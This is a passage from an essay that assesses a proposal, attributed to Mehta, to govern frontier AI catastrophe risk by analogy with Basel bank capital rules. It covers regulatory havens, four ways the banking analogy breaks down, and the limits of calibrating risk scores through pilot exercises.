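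Delay is also more dangerous for AI. While governments put off the 2016 standard, banks remained subject to Basel 2.5, an inferior rule. AI developers have no earlier catastrophe limit to fall back on, so a ten-year delay like the one in banking could leave many generations of models without any numerical limit.

To address havens, Mehta proposes international minimum standards, a public record of each country's progress, mutual recognition of rules and a link to export controls. Mehta does not expect every country to join, but thinks agreement among the United States, the European Union and a third major jurisdiction would do much to deter companies from moving. Banking gives some reason for caution, because the Basel Committee's largest member still had not adopted the reform almost eleven years later, despite a consensus standard and decades of cooperation.

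### Where the analogy with banking breaks down

The most basic difference is that capital can absorb a bank's losses but not an extinction. After a banking crisis, regulators can study what happened and rewrite the rules, as the Basel Committee did. A limit on extinction risk has to work the first time, because regulators could not learn from an extinction afterward.

Mehta lists four more differences:

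- An AI system's capability is not an amount on a balance sheet, so auditors have no accounts that must add up.
- No market constantly reprices the risk that a developer creates, as lenders and trading partners do for a bank.
- AI capabilities change over weeks or months, while credit cycles last for years.
- There is no lender of last resort. A central bank can flood a failing financial system with money, but nobody has an equivalent tool once a misaligned AI system has spread.

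The lack of accounts could be partly fixed. Christoph points out that data centres already meter, log and bill their computing power, so an auditor could verify how much was used. But the same amount of computing can produce a harmless model or a dangerous one. Markets are unlikely to supply the missing information either, because a developer's share price reflects what its owners expect to lose, and most of the harm would fall on others.

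An AI Frontiers article is more hopeful about finance as a model for handling speed. It argues that slow-moving fields such as nuclear power are poor models for AI, while trading floors have learned to cope with the risk of losing millions in seconds. It recommends borrowing finance's way of organising people, with one person in charge of each type of risk and regular committee meetings among them. That structure could carry over easily. The statistical methods would be harder to transfer, because a bank that changes its positions every hour can still value them at yesterday's prices and those of 2008, whereas a new AI model may do things that no earlier model could, so the old data may not apply to it at all.

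The absence of a lender of last resort matters less for smaller disasters. If a cyberattack costs $1 billion, governments and insurers can compensate the victims, and the developer can withdraw the model that made the attack possible. Money set aside beforehand would help pay the compensation. The banking analogy is therefore most useful for harms that a society can recover from. It weakens as the harm grows, although the largest harms are the main reason to count severity.

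Mehta also considers the sharper objection that, without accounts, market prices or slow cycles, the proposed scores are "estimates layered on estimates", and that the American agency Mehta would put in charge is currently disinclined to enforce anything. The system might then look like bank regulation but lack the conditions that make it work, and so give false assurance. Mehta replies that the proposal copies what the Basel rules do, not their exact form, and that the scores are a starting point for measurement. Pilot exercises would calibrate the scores and could prove them wrong.

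The reply is reasonable for the response system. The exercises would simulate events such as an attempt to steal an internal model, and would measure how quickly people sort the reports, contain the problem and disclose it. But a simulated theft can't show whether a robustness score of 0.75 corresponds to a tolerable risk of catastrophe, because nobody observes how often systems with that score cause one. Until someone can test that link, a regulator could use the scores to decide which systems to examine first, but a passing score would not be evidence that a system is safe.
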